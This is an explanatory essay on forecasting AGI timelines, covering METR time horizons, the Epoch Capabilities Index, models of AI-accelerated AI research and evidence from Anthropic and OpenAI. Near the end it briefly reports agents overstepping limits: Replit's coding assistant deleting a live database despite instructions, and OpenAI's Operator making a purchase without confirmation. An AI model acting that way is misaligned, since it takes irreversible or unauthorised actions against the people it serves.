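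METR (2026) saw the same difference in September when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. METR judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable results, mainly because it did well in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Results on checkable tasks are good evidence of how fast AI is improving, while results on judgement tasks are a reason to expect AGI later than that speed implies, though nobody has enough data yet to say how much later.

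### A second measure: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids dependence on any one set of tasks by combining many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI built it on item-response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The method estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time:

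expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose *a* is 1 for two benchmarks with difficulties of 0 and 2. A model with a capability of 1 should score 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If another model has been tested only on the hard one and scored 50%, its capability is 2, and it should score about 88% on the easy one. Models tested on both benchmarks make this comparison possible, so an index can continue after scores on its older benchmarks reach their ceilings.

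However, a point on the index has no everyday meaning, whereas METR's formula, which has almost the same form, ties difficulty to human hours. Nguyen and Fithian describe the choice as a trade-off between covering more benchmarks and having a unit people can interpret. A high ECI also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top of the index fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

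Forecasters can use a model's ECI score to estimate its horizon when METR hasn't measured it. They fit a line relating ECI scores to the logarithms of horizons for models that have both, then use that line to estimate the new model's horizon. This is useful as a check, but for the strongest models it extends the line beyond the range in which METR's measurements were reliable.

Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred in this way with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about tasks inside their own companies, and argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's trend is badly misleading about real work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. The inferred horizon for the best model of September 2026 was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's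 agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

The direction of this result is convincing, since OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks. Its size is much less certain. With the *b* of 0.6 from the earlier example, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 130 hours, more than three times the horizon of one working week that METR's update reportedly found. Part of the gap may therefore come from the conversion between the ECI and hours.

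An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that an agent can't do however short they are, perhaps because it lacks a password or the request makes no sense. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible for the agent, it needs 94% success on the others to reach 80% overall. With the same *b*, this makes the 80% horizon five times shorter. If 19% are impossible, it becomes about 32 times shorter, and above 20% there is no 80% horizon. The 50% horizon would fall by less than half in the first two cases, so it is a better basis for comparison. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to the argument. Such tasks should count against the agent only if an employee could have done them.

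### Exponential or faster

In March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. It also saw no sign of the slowdown that would suggest an S-shaped curve. The doubling time has since shortened. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Growth may be faster than exponential, or it may have switched once from a slow exponential to a faster one.

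The argument for a single change is that developers greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning after 2023. The computing power used for it could grow very quickly while it was a small part of the total, but once it is a large part, it can't grow much faster than the total. On this view, the doubling time should lengthen again. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI capability, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning should help most. A fourth measure, which developers had not targeted with this training, showed no acceleration, but there was too little earlier data to be confident.

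The argument for continued acceleration is that AI now speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic's models have gained ECI points twice as fast since October 2025, matching the doubled pace METR found at the company. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. If the relationship between the ECI and the time horizon still holds, doubling the points gained per year halves the horizon's doubling time. If better models also shorten the next doubling, growth is faster than exponential. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that simply extrapolating this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year.

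A small amount of compounding makes little difference at first and an enormous difference later. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for *n* doublings is:

3.6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.9) months

The horizon still reaches a working month in about 7 months, but it reaches a working year in 16 months instead of 20. As *n* grows without limit, the total time approaches 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in three years. If intervals are as wide as those for Opus 4.6, measurements in mid-2027 could hardly distinguish this from an ordinary exponential. Models of AI-assisted research that take the horizon as an input therefore depend heavily on whether they assume that doubling times shrink, which the horizon data can't yet test.

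Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to the whole question because capability has no scale on which every step represents the same improvement. Hours are such a scale for time, but doubling the hours may not double anything about the AI. If each doubling is an equal step in difficulty, exponential growth in the horizon is the same as steady growth in capability. The objection is a good reason to specify what is growing when calling AI progress exponential. It is a weaker objection to a forecast that agents will complete month-long software tasks by a certain date, because that forecast is in hours and needs no scale of capability.

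### Whether any horizon amounts to AGI

No time horizon on METR's tasks is enough by itself to establish AGI, because the tasks cover only a few technical fields. If agents had a horizon of one working year in software but a horizon a thousand times shorter in another profession, the tasks they could complete half the time in that profession would be only about two hours long.

If the tasks were instead a fair sample of all non-physical work, a finite horizon might be enough, since companies divide large projects and few employees work for a year without anyone checking the results. A horizon of one month could cover most of what a typical office worker does between reviews. But the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. With a *b* of 0.6, an agent with a one-month (167-hour) horizon at 50% success has a horizon of about 34 hours at 80% and about 50 minutes at 99%. An employer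 who needs work to be right nearly every time would still have to check most of it.

People also fail at long tasks, and METR's measure doesn't compare their failure rate with the agents'. Suppose skilled people complete 40% of year-long projects and an agent completes 45%. The agent's 50% horizon would be less than a year, even though the agent succeeds more often than people on year-long projects. A test for AGI should therefore compare agents with people on the same tasks at each length, including the tasks that people fail.

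Until someone runs such a test, a forecaster turning the trend into an AGI date has to choose a horizon as the threshold. Choosing a working year instead of a working month makes the forecast date about 13 months later at the fast rate and 25 months later at the slow one.

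## Modelling AI that speeds up its own development

AI now does part of the research that improves AI, and extending a trend line leaves out this likely cause of faster progress. If better models make researchers faster, the next models arrive sooner and can do more of the research. Whether this loop produces runaway growth or fades depends on a few numbers, and forecasters who agree that the loop exists can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

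### A minimal version of the loop

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a note that Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026, contains one of the shortest complete models. It tracks *S*, the efficiency of AI software. When *S* doubles, developers need half as much computing power for the same result. Its growth depends on the number of human researchers *L*, the computing power *C* and the share *f* of research tasks that AI can do:

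growth rate of *S* = (*L* ÷ (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(−β)

People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When AI does half of the tasks, the same people do research twice as fast. At 90% they are 10 times as fast, and at 99% they are 100 times as fast. The exponent α reduces these gains, because extra labour adds less when researchers share the same computers for experiments. If α is 0.25, 100 times the labour produces only about 3.2 times as much research. The exponent ζ similarly reduces the gains from extra computing power.

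The last factor represents diminishing returns. As the easy improvements run out, the same amount of research raises *S* by a smaller percentage. If β is 0.5, the growth rate from a given research effort halves once software is four times as efficient.

The loop closes because *f* rises as AI improves. The model sets the ratio of automated to remaining tasks, *f* ÷ (1 − *f*), equal to (*C* × *S* ÷ *E*)^*v*. Here *C* × *S* is effective compute, and *E* is the amount at which AI can do half of the tasks. A higher *v* means that better AI turns into more automation sooner. When AI does nearly everything, 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) is almost the same as that ratio. Substituting it into the first equation, with a fixed number of people and computers, gives:

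growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^(*v*α − β)

Growth speeds up if *v*α is larger than β and slows if it is smaller. Each tenfold improvement in software makes growth 26% faster if *v*α − β is 0.1, and 21% slower if it is −0.1.

In METR's ranges, *v* is between 0.24 and 0.67, α is at most 0.35 and β is between 0.3 and 1. *v*α is therefore at most 0.23, so in this model the loop always fades unless developers keep adding people and computers.

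The equation leaves out research judgment, which people in the field call research taste: the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. Better judgment gets more out of each experiment, so it helps even when computing power is scarce. If it multiplies research output by *S*^τ, growth speeds up when *v*α + τ is larger than β. With *v*α at 0.1 and β at 0.4, any τ above 0.3 is enough. So someone who expects AI to acquire good research judgment can predict an explosion while assuming the same diminishing returns that make growth fade in METR's model.

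### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model includes research judgment and divides the future into three stages. It has 33 parameters, compared with eight in METR's model.

AI takes over coding in the first stage. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and the curve levels off at 105%. A share above 100% has no literal meaning, but the higher ceiling ensures that AI can do all of the coding at some level of capability. The model can therefore reach Automated Coder, whereas METR's curve only approaches 100% and always leaves some work for people. The model then combines coding labour with computing power for experiments, treating them as slight complements, so unlimited computing power with the same workforce would not produce unlimited progress.

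In the next stage, AI's research judgment improves until a company could do without human researchers, a milestone called Superhuman AI Researcher. How much it can improve is mostly a guess. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the gap between a median and a top human researcher at a factor of about four.

After that, AI runs the research itself. If each improvement in its judgment brings the next one sooner, even though ideas are getting harder to find, AI in the model quickly reaches superintelligence, meaning it is far better than the best people at everything. Otherwise progress slows until more computing power arrives. In August the group began to simulate the training run a developer needs before it can benefit from a new algorithm, which made very fast growth less likely. The model still leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making chips.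 Including it would make slow growth less likely.

Early versions of the model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute Automated Coder needed. A forecaster had to choose a horizon long enough for the job and decide whether each doubling would be easier to achieve than the one before. METR found that changing this last assumption could move Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Existing measurements of time horizons can't settle which assumption is right, so the other 32 parameters made the date look more precise than it was.

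### METR's alternative

METR's simpler model estimates automation directly, without using time horizons. It assumes that AI could do 25 to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, when software efficiency was growing about fivefold a year. In the model, human labour doubles and computing power grows 2.6-fold each year until 2029, after which both grow more slowly. Kwa ran the model many times, drawing random values for the uncertain parameters from their ranges. The median run reached 99% automation in 2032.

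Even without an explosion, most runs had 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, because developers kept adding labour and computers while AI took over more tasks.

The date is most sensitive to β and *v*. Fixing β at 0.9, near the pessimistic end, moves the median only to 2034, and the median passes 2036 only if automation is also slow. Kwa goes too far in concluding that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Kwa describes the ranges as "basically educated guesses", and AI did too little research before 2025 for anyone to test the model against the past. People also remain the bottleneck at 99% automation, so reaching that level does not mean AI researchers can replace them.

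### From *AI 2027* to August 2026

*AI 2027* is a narrative built around the same loop. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the loop takes AI past the human level in mid-2027 and to superintelligence by early 2028. Lifland's model at the time put the arrival of a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than Automated Coder, in December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because unknown mistakes in the model seemed more likely to make its date too early than too late.

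The AI Futures Model replaced that earlier model in December 2025 and gave later dates, which the group has since brought forward twice. These are the medians for Automated Coder:

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April the AI Futures Project gave the faster trend in METR's time horizons as a main reason for the change. Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5. But Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also reduced the 80% horizon needed for Automated Coder from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that reduction alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total shift.

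In August the group added two methods that depend less on time horizons. Its favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus 1:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, ending in May 2028.

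The forecast depends heavily on the current uplift. Starting from 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April, gives September 2027. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo regarded as roughly the lowest believable value, gives spring 2030. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, as the full model does, adds less than four months. This approach improves on time horizons because researchers can already measure its most uncertain input.

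The other new method extrapolates revenue. The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and the forecaster guesses how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, warns that the combined revenue of several companies can accelerate without any of them growing faster. The leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, but this could be because fast-growing Anthropic had become a larger part of the total. In November, Anthropic reported quarterly growth of 47% in a securities filing, or about 4.7-fold a year, a little below the 5- to 7-fold that the group had assumed.

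With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, but Kokotajlo may have had a date in mind when he chose the inputs. The disagreement within the group is better evidence of how uncertain the forecast was. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for Automated Coder ended in April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

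METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gave forecasters their best outside evidence so far about AI speeding up its own development. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company. The team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not test those models.

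METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the team was not unanimous.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. A chart in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), shows growth rising from about 15 points a year to about 29 in October 2025. METR estimates the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

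When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Either way, the whole industry has not necessarily doubled its pace.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thought other factors probably played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers accelerate.

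*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic invited the investigation while preparing to sell shares to the public. A reputation for rapid progress could attract investors, but the company's public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

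### From "twice as fast" to 2027

Forecasters who use METR's result in a model have to separate AI's contribution from other causes. Speed-ups multiply, so if AI accounts for 80% of a twofold acceleration, its contribution is 2^0.8, or 1.74. Other causes contribute 2^0.2, or 1.15, and 1.74 × 1.15 = 2. Lifland and colleagues round AI's contribution to 1.7. Replacing the 2 with 1.3 or 3, the ends of METR's range, gives 1.2 or 2.4. Using the 1.4 figure for models from every developer gives 1.3.

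Few forecasters had expected anything close to 1.7. The group had given less than 4% to Kokotajlo's distribution from August. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In a small 2025 survey, METR had asked about a larger acceleration, in which effective compute would grow as much in two years before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among eight experts and 8% among ten superforecasters.

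A surprise this large can mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. A forecaster who trusted the model would start with a 4% probability that the speed-up is real. To raise that to 50%, they would need evidence 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. The published evidence allows ratios of only 1.1 to 2.9. Someone who already doubted the model would need much weaker evidence, and METR's team also saw evidence that isn't public.

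The group accepted the result and forecast Superhuman AI Researcher by several methods:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much extra speed-up each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
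| Extrapolating Anthropic's data on how much research it has automated | late 2027 |
| Extrapolating staff reports of their own speed-up | mid-2028 |

The group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and its members give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The speed-up they infer is five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*, although they calculated in July that measured progress was only about three-quarters as fast as in the scenario.

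The February date deserves the least weight. Keeping only the runs that match the estimate of 1.7 treats a tentative estimate as a fact, and it selects the rare runs in which almost everything went fast. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later. The other methods mostly ignore the effect of further automation, so their dates should be too late if that effect is strong. But they all rely on data from the same company, so their agreement is weak evidence that the data are right.

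### What the companies report about their own research

OpenAI reported on 18 November that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In the logistic formula for time horizons, with the *b* of 0.6 used in the earlier examples, this rise corresponds to about 1.7 doublings of the horizon in seven months, or one every four months. That is close to METR's recent trend, even though these tasks come from real work. The comparison is rough, because researchers probably hand over different tasks as agents improve. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

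In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If the share kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 99% in early 2028. If it followed an S-shaped curve fitted to the same two points, it would reach 99% around June 2027. Mowshowitz quotes a more careful extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and has plausibly automated nearly all of it by the end of 2027.

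The 26% seems too small to explain a 1.7-fold acceleration. In METR's simple equation, automating 26% of tasks makes labour 1.35 times as productive. With α at 0.25, research then goes only 8% faster. For research to go 1.7 times as fast, AI would have to do about 88% of the tasks. Both figures can be right only if Claude also greatly speeds up the work that people still lead, or if extra labour speeds up research much more than the equation assumes. The first explanation has some support. One researcher told METR that staff now test far more ideas than before, when each experiment took a day or two to program and some weren't worth that time.

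Cotra works backwards from the twofold acceleration to estimate how much faster researchers must work. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so to double its overall pace, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas, and if labour and computing power matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Because the easy ideas run out sooner, Cotra settles on about 10. This is like giving each researcher ten days of work for every calendar day, which a company couldn't match by hiring ten times as many people.

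Anthropic's staff said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. The figure came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji, and Brinsa notes that METR treated it as very loose evidence. An earlier METR experiment gives good reason for caution about such self-reports. In early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to publish the wording of a survey that had produced a fourfold figure and to state how long people had spent answering.

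Controlled experiments probably understate how much AI speeds up programmers, whereas surveys probably overstate it. When METR tried to repeat its experiment, many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks this probably made the measured speed-up too low, since the people who gained most from AI were missing (METR, 2026).

Counting code is a way to estimate how much AI speeds up research without relying on people's opinions. Anthropic's contributors produced 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. Under a standard economic formula, their overall output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This estimate changes surprisingly little with how well extra code can substitute for other work.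 If it is a poor substitute, researchers will have shifted time away from coding, so AI must have made coding much faster to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they will have spent more time coding, so a smaller gain in speed explains the same increase.

Speeding up researchers by a factor of 2.8 less than doubles the pace of progress. Using Greenblatt's rough exponent of 0.55 for labour, Kwa gets 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. The result falls to about 1.5 if AI writes 1.8 times as many lines for the same function, a figure Kwa takes from sketchy data.

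The method already seems to be failing. According to Anthropic's October securities filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. By the same calculation, overall progress would have sped up by a factor of about 2.8, well above METR's estimate. Either the two counts measure different things or much of the new code is worth very little. Kwa had warned about code that people would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for drawing diagrams of a project's tasks.

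### Whether the acceleration will last

A constant speed-up eventually stops producing faster growth. In the minimal equation, making researchers 10 times as productive raises the growth rate at first, but *S* then grows faster and diminishing returns set in sooner. Cotra likewise argues that AI's contribution has to keep increasing to hold progress at its new pace. If models stopped getting better at research in 2027, progress would drift back towards its old rate.

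*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details, and the most important limit may be one that AI hasn't reached yet. METR also judged that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs of such contributions. AI may greatly speed up coding but still leave people waiting for experiments to finish or unsure which one to run next.

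Limited computing power is a better argument against an explosion within months than against fast progress over several years. Kwa notes that computing power for AI is tripling every year. With an exponent of 0.45, that raises research input by a factor of 1.6 a year even if AI gets no better at research. Labour and computing power both grow quickly in METR's simple model, so their relative importance has little effect on the forecast date. A forecaster who expects spending on computers to stall before 2030 should forecast a later date.

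The record of acceleration covers only about a year. With only Anthropic's public models, the rise in scores could be a single jump in spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared. Including newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a lasting change look more likely. But METR says Anthropic's benchmarks are nearing their ceilings, so the index will become less useful to forecasters.

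Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have also assumed that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, although the group campaigns for them to pause or slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. If it did, Superhuman AI Researcher might not arrive in 2027, but that wouldn't show that the model was wrong. Anyone forecasting when it will actually arrive has to choose a later date to allow for a slowdown.

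## Turning a long-range forecast into dated predictions about agents

A forecaster can work backwards from a forecast for 2030 to predictions about next year. If agents are to do nearly all office work by the end of 2029, many companies will have to let them run whole processes in 2028, and some will have to try it in 2027. Each step gives a prediction that resolves within 6 to 24 months. Predictions over a shorter period mostly test models that developers have already trained, and those over a longer period resolve too late to be much use.

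Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make officials who plan around late dates reconsider: agents completing software projects that take several weeks on their own, and AI largely automating more than half of AI research. Both need more exact wording. For example, an agent could finish a long project in a test, at a company where an engineer checks its work, or at a company where nobody does, and these are very different achievements.

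### A ladder for agents

| Rung | What has happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test | An agent completes a task under test conditions | Success rates on new tasks, with several runs of each |
| Reviewed work | It does the task for a real employer or customer, and a person checks the result | The share of work that reviewers accept, the time they spend correcting it, and trials that compare workers with and without the agent |
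| Unreviewed work | Its work takes effect before anyone checks it | The share of cases nobody checks, the rate and cost of errors, and contracts that say who pays for them |
| Money and signatures | It can spend money or commit someone to a contract | Spending limits, completed payments, refunds, disputes and fraud |
| Economic scale | Enough agents do this to affect national figures | Hours worked, output per hour, employment and prices |

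The idea of giving each stage its own evidence comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. The stages apply to one kind of task at a time. A household might let an agent spend $20 on groceries years before a hospital lets one send out test results unchecked.

Because most tests are cleaner than real work, some researchers now give agents long, messy tasks in the real world and study a few attempts closely. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* introduces CRUX, a project that runs such tests regularly. According to daily.dev, an agent in the project's first test built a breathing-exercise app and published it in Apple's App Store for about $1,000, making two errors. This is closer to real work than a benchmark, but an agent could succeed once and still have a low success rate,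 and the test didn't involve a customer who wanted the app.

An agent can be very useful when people check its work and still be far from working unchecked. Suppose it makes a mistake in 5% of cases, checking a case costs $2, and checkers catch every mistake. If a mistake costs $100, leaving the work unchecked costs an average of $5 a case, so the employer should keep checking until the error rate falls below 2%. If a mistake costs $10,000, the rate has to fall below 0.02%, which is 1/250 of the original rate.

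Agents with the same average error rate can also differ in how predictable their errors are. Suppose one agent always succeeds at three-quarters of its tasks and always fails at the rest, while another has a 75% chance of success on every task. An employer can give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but has to check everything from the second. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on each task. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.25.

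Researchers tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their measure of reliability includes how well an agent copes with faults and predicts when it is likely to fail. The finding may not hold for newer models. They score safety separately because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1%. One of their examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

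**From unreviewed work to money and signatures.** An employer could reasonably trust an agent to sort the company's invoices but not to pay them. A payment is often hard to recover, whereas a misfiled document is easy to move, and other people can profit from deceiving an agent that can pay. Rabanser and colleagues also mention OpenAI's Operator, which bought something without the user's confirmation.

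In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes a passage that estimates the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That gain is a quarter of the share of hours, so at the same rate AI would have to assist with 4% of work hours to raise productivity by 1%. Agents that replace whole hours of work would have a larger effect per hour, but if only a few thousand companies used them, the effect could still not show up in national data.

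### Choosing signs that favour one view

A prediction is informative only if it is likelier on one view than on its rival. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2030. The sign is that ten large insurers will let agents settle claims unchecked by the end of 2027. The forecaster gives the sign an 80% chance if AGI is coming before 2030 and a 40% chance if it isn't. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of AGI before 2030 for each result:

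If the sign appears: (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 ÷ 0.52 = 46%

If it doesn't: (0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.06 ÷ 0.48 = 12.5%

The calculation is simpler with odds. The forecaster starts at odds of 3 to 7 for the early view. The sign is twice as likely if that view is right (80 ÷ 40), so seeing it doubles the odds to 6 to 7. Not seeing it is a third as likely (20 ÷ 60), so the odds fall to 1 to 7. In this example, not seeing the sign is stronger evidence than seeing it, because it changes the odds by a factor of three instead of two.

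The forecaster gives the sign a 52% chance of appearing, so the weighted average of the two possible updated forecasts is 0.52 × 46% + 0.48 × 12.5% = 30%, the same as the original forecast. Nobody can reasonably expect a test to raise or lower their forecast on average. It is therefore a mistake to treat both the success and the failure of a product launch as a reason to expect AGI sooner.

Seeing a sign that everyone expects should barely change a forecast. If another benchmark has a 95% chance of reaching its ceiling on the early view and a 90% chance on the other, seeing it happen raises the probability of the early view from 30% to only 31%. If it doesn't happen, that probability falls to about 18%, so such a prediction is worth recording mainly in case it fails.

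"AGI isn't coming before 2030" also covers very different views. The 40% in the example could be an average of these:

| View | Starting probability | Chance of the sign | Probability after the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2030 | 30% | 80% | 46% |
| AGI in the 2030s | 30% | 60% | 35% |
| AGI later or never | 40% | 25% | 19% |

The sign is 3.2 times as likely under the earliest forecast (2029) as under the latest, but only 1.3 times as likely as under the middle forecast (2033). Seeing it would therefore be good evidence against a very late date, but weak evidence for 2029 over 2033.

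A second sign with the same probabilities of 80% and 40% would raise the forecast from 46% to 63%, but only if the two signs are independent under each view. If both appear because one company released a better model, the second adds little. The forecaster should also write down the probabilities before seeing the result, because it is easier to adjust them afterwards to suit a preferred conclusion.

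### Why the upper rungs could take decades

In April 2025, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also at Princeton, made the main case for a long delay in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI to have profound effects. But they expect these to take decades, because people have to turn new methods into products, adopt them and then reorganise their work around them. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that on this view progress itself depends on feedback from real use, so a laboratory can't finish the technology first and release it afterwards.

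Reliability is one reason for the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether they will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every situation. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's checks but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

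Malpractice law, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices also discourage doctors from handing decisions over to AI. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI, including for transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024.

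Then companies have to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly find that AI speeds up a part of the process that wasn't causing the delay. If a permit takes an hour to write and three months to approve, an agent that writes it in a minute barely shortens the wait. Institutions can also keep a bad arrangement for decades. For example, air traffic control still uses technology from the mid-20th century.

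They expect this delay even if AI's capabilities keep improving rapidly, so success in tests is weak evidence against their view. Their evidence that people change slowly is less convincing. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. But use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to select such a model automatically, so most of those users didn't need years to adapt once the product improved.

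### Why adoption could be fast

The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest adopters will set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The figures suggest that professionals adopt AI quickly when they review its work, but they are weak evidence about unreviewed work, since a doctor who consults a chatbot still makes the decision and is responsible for it.

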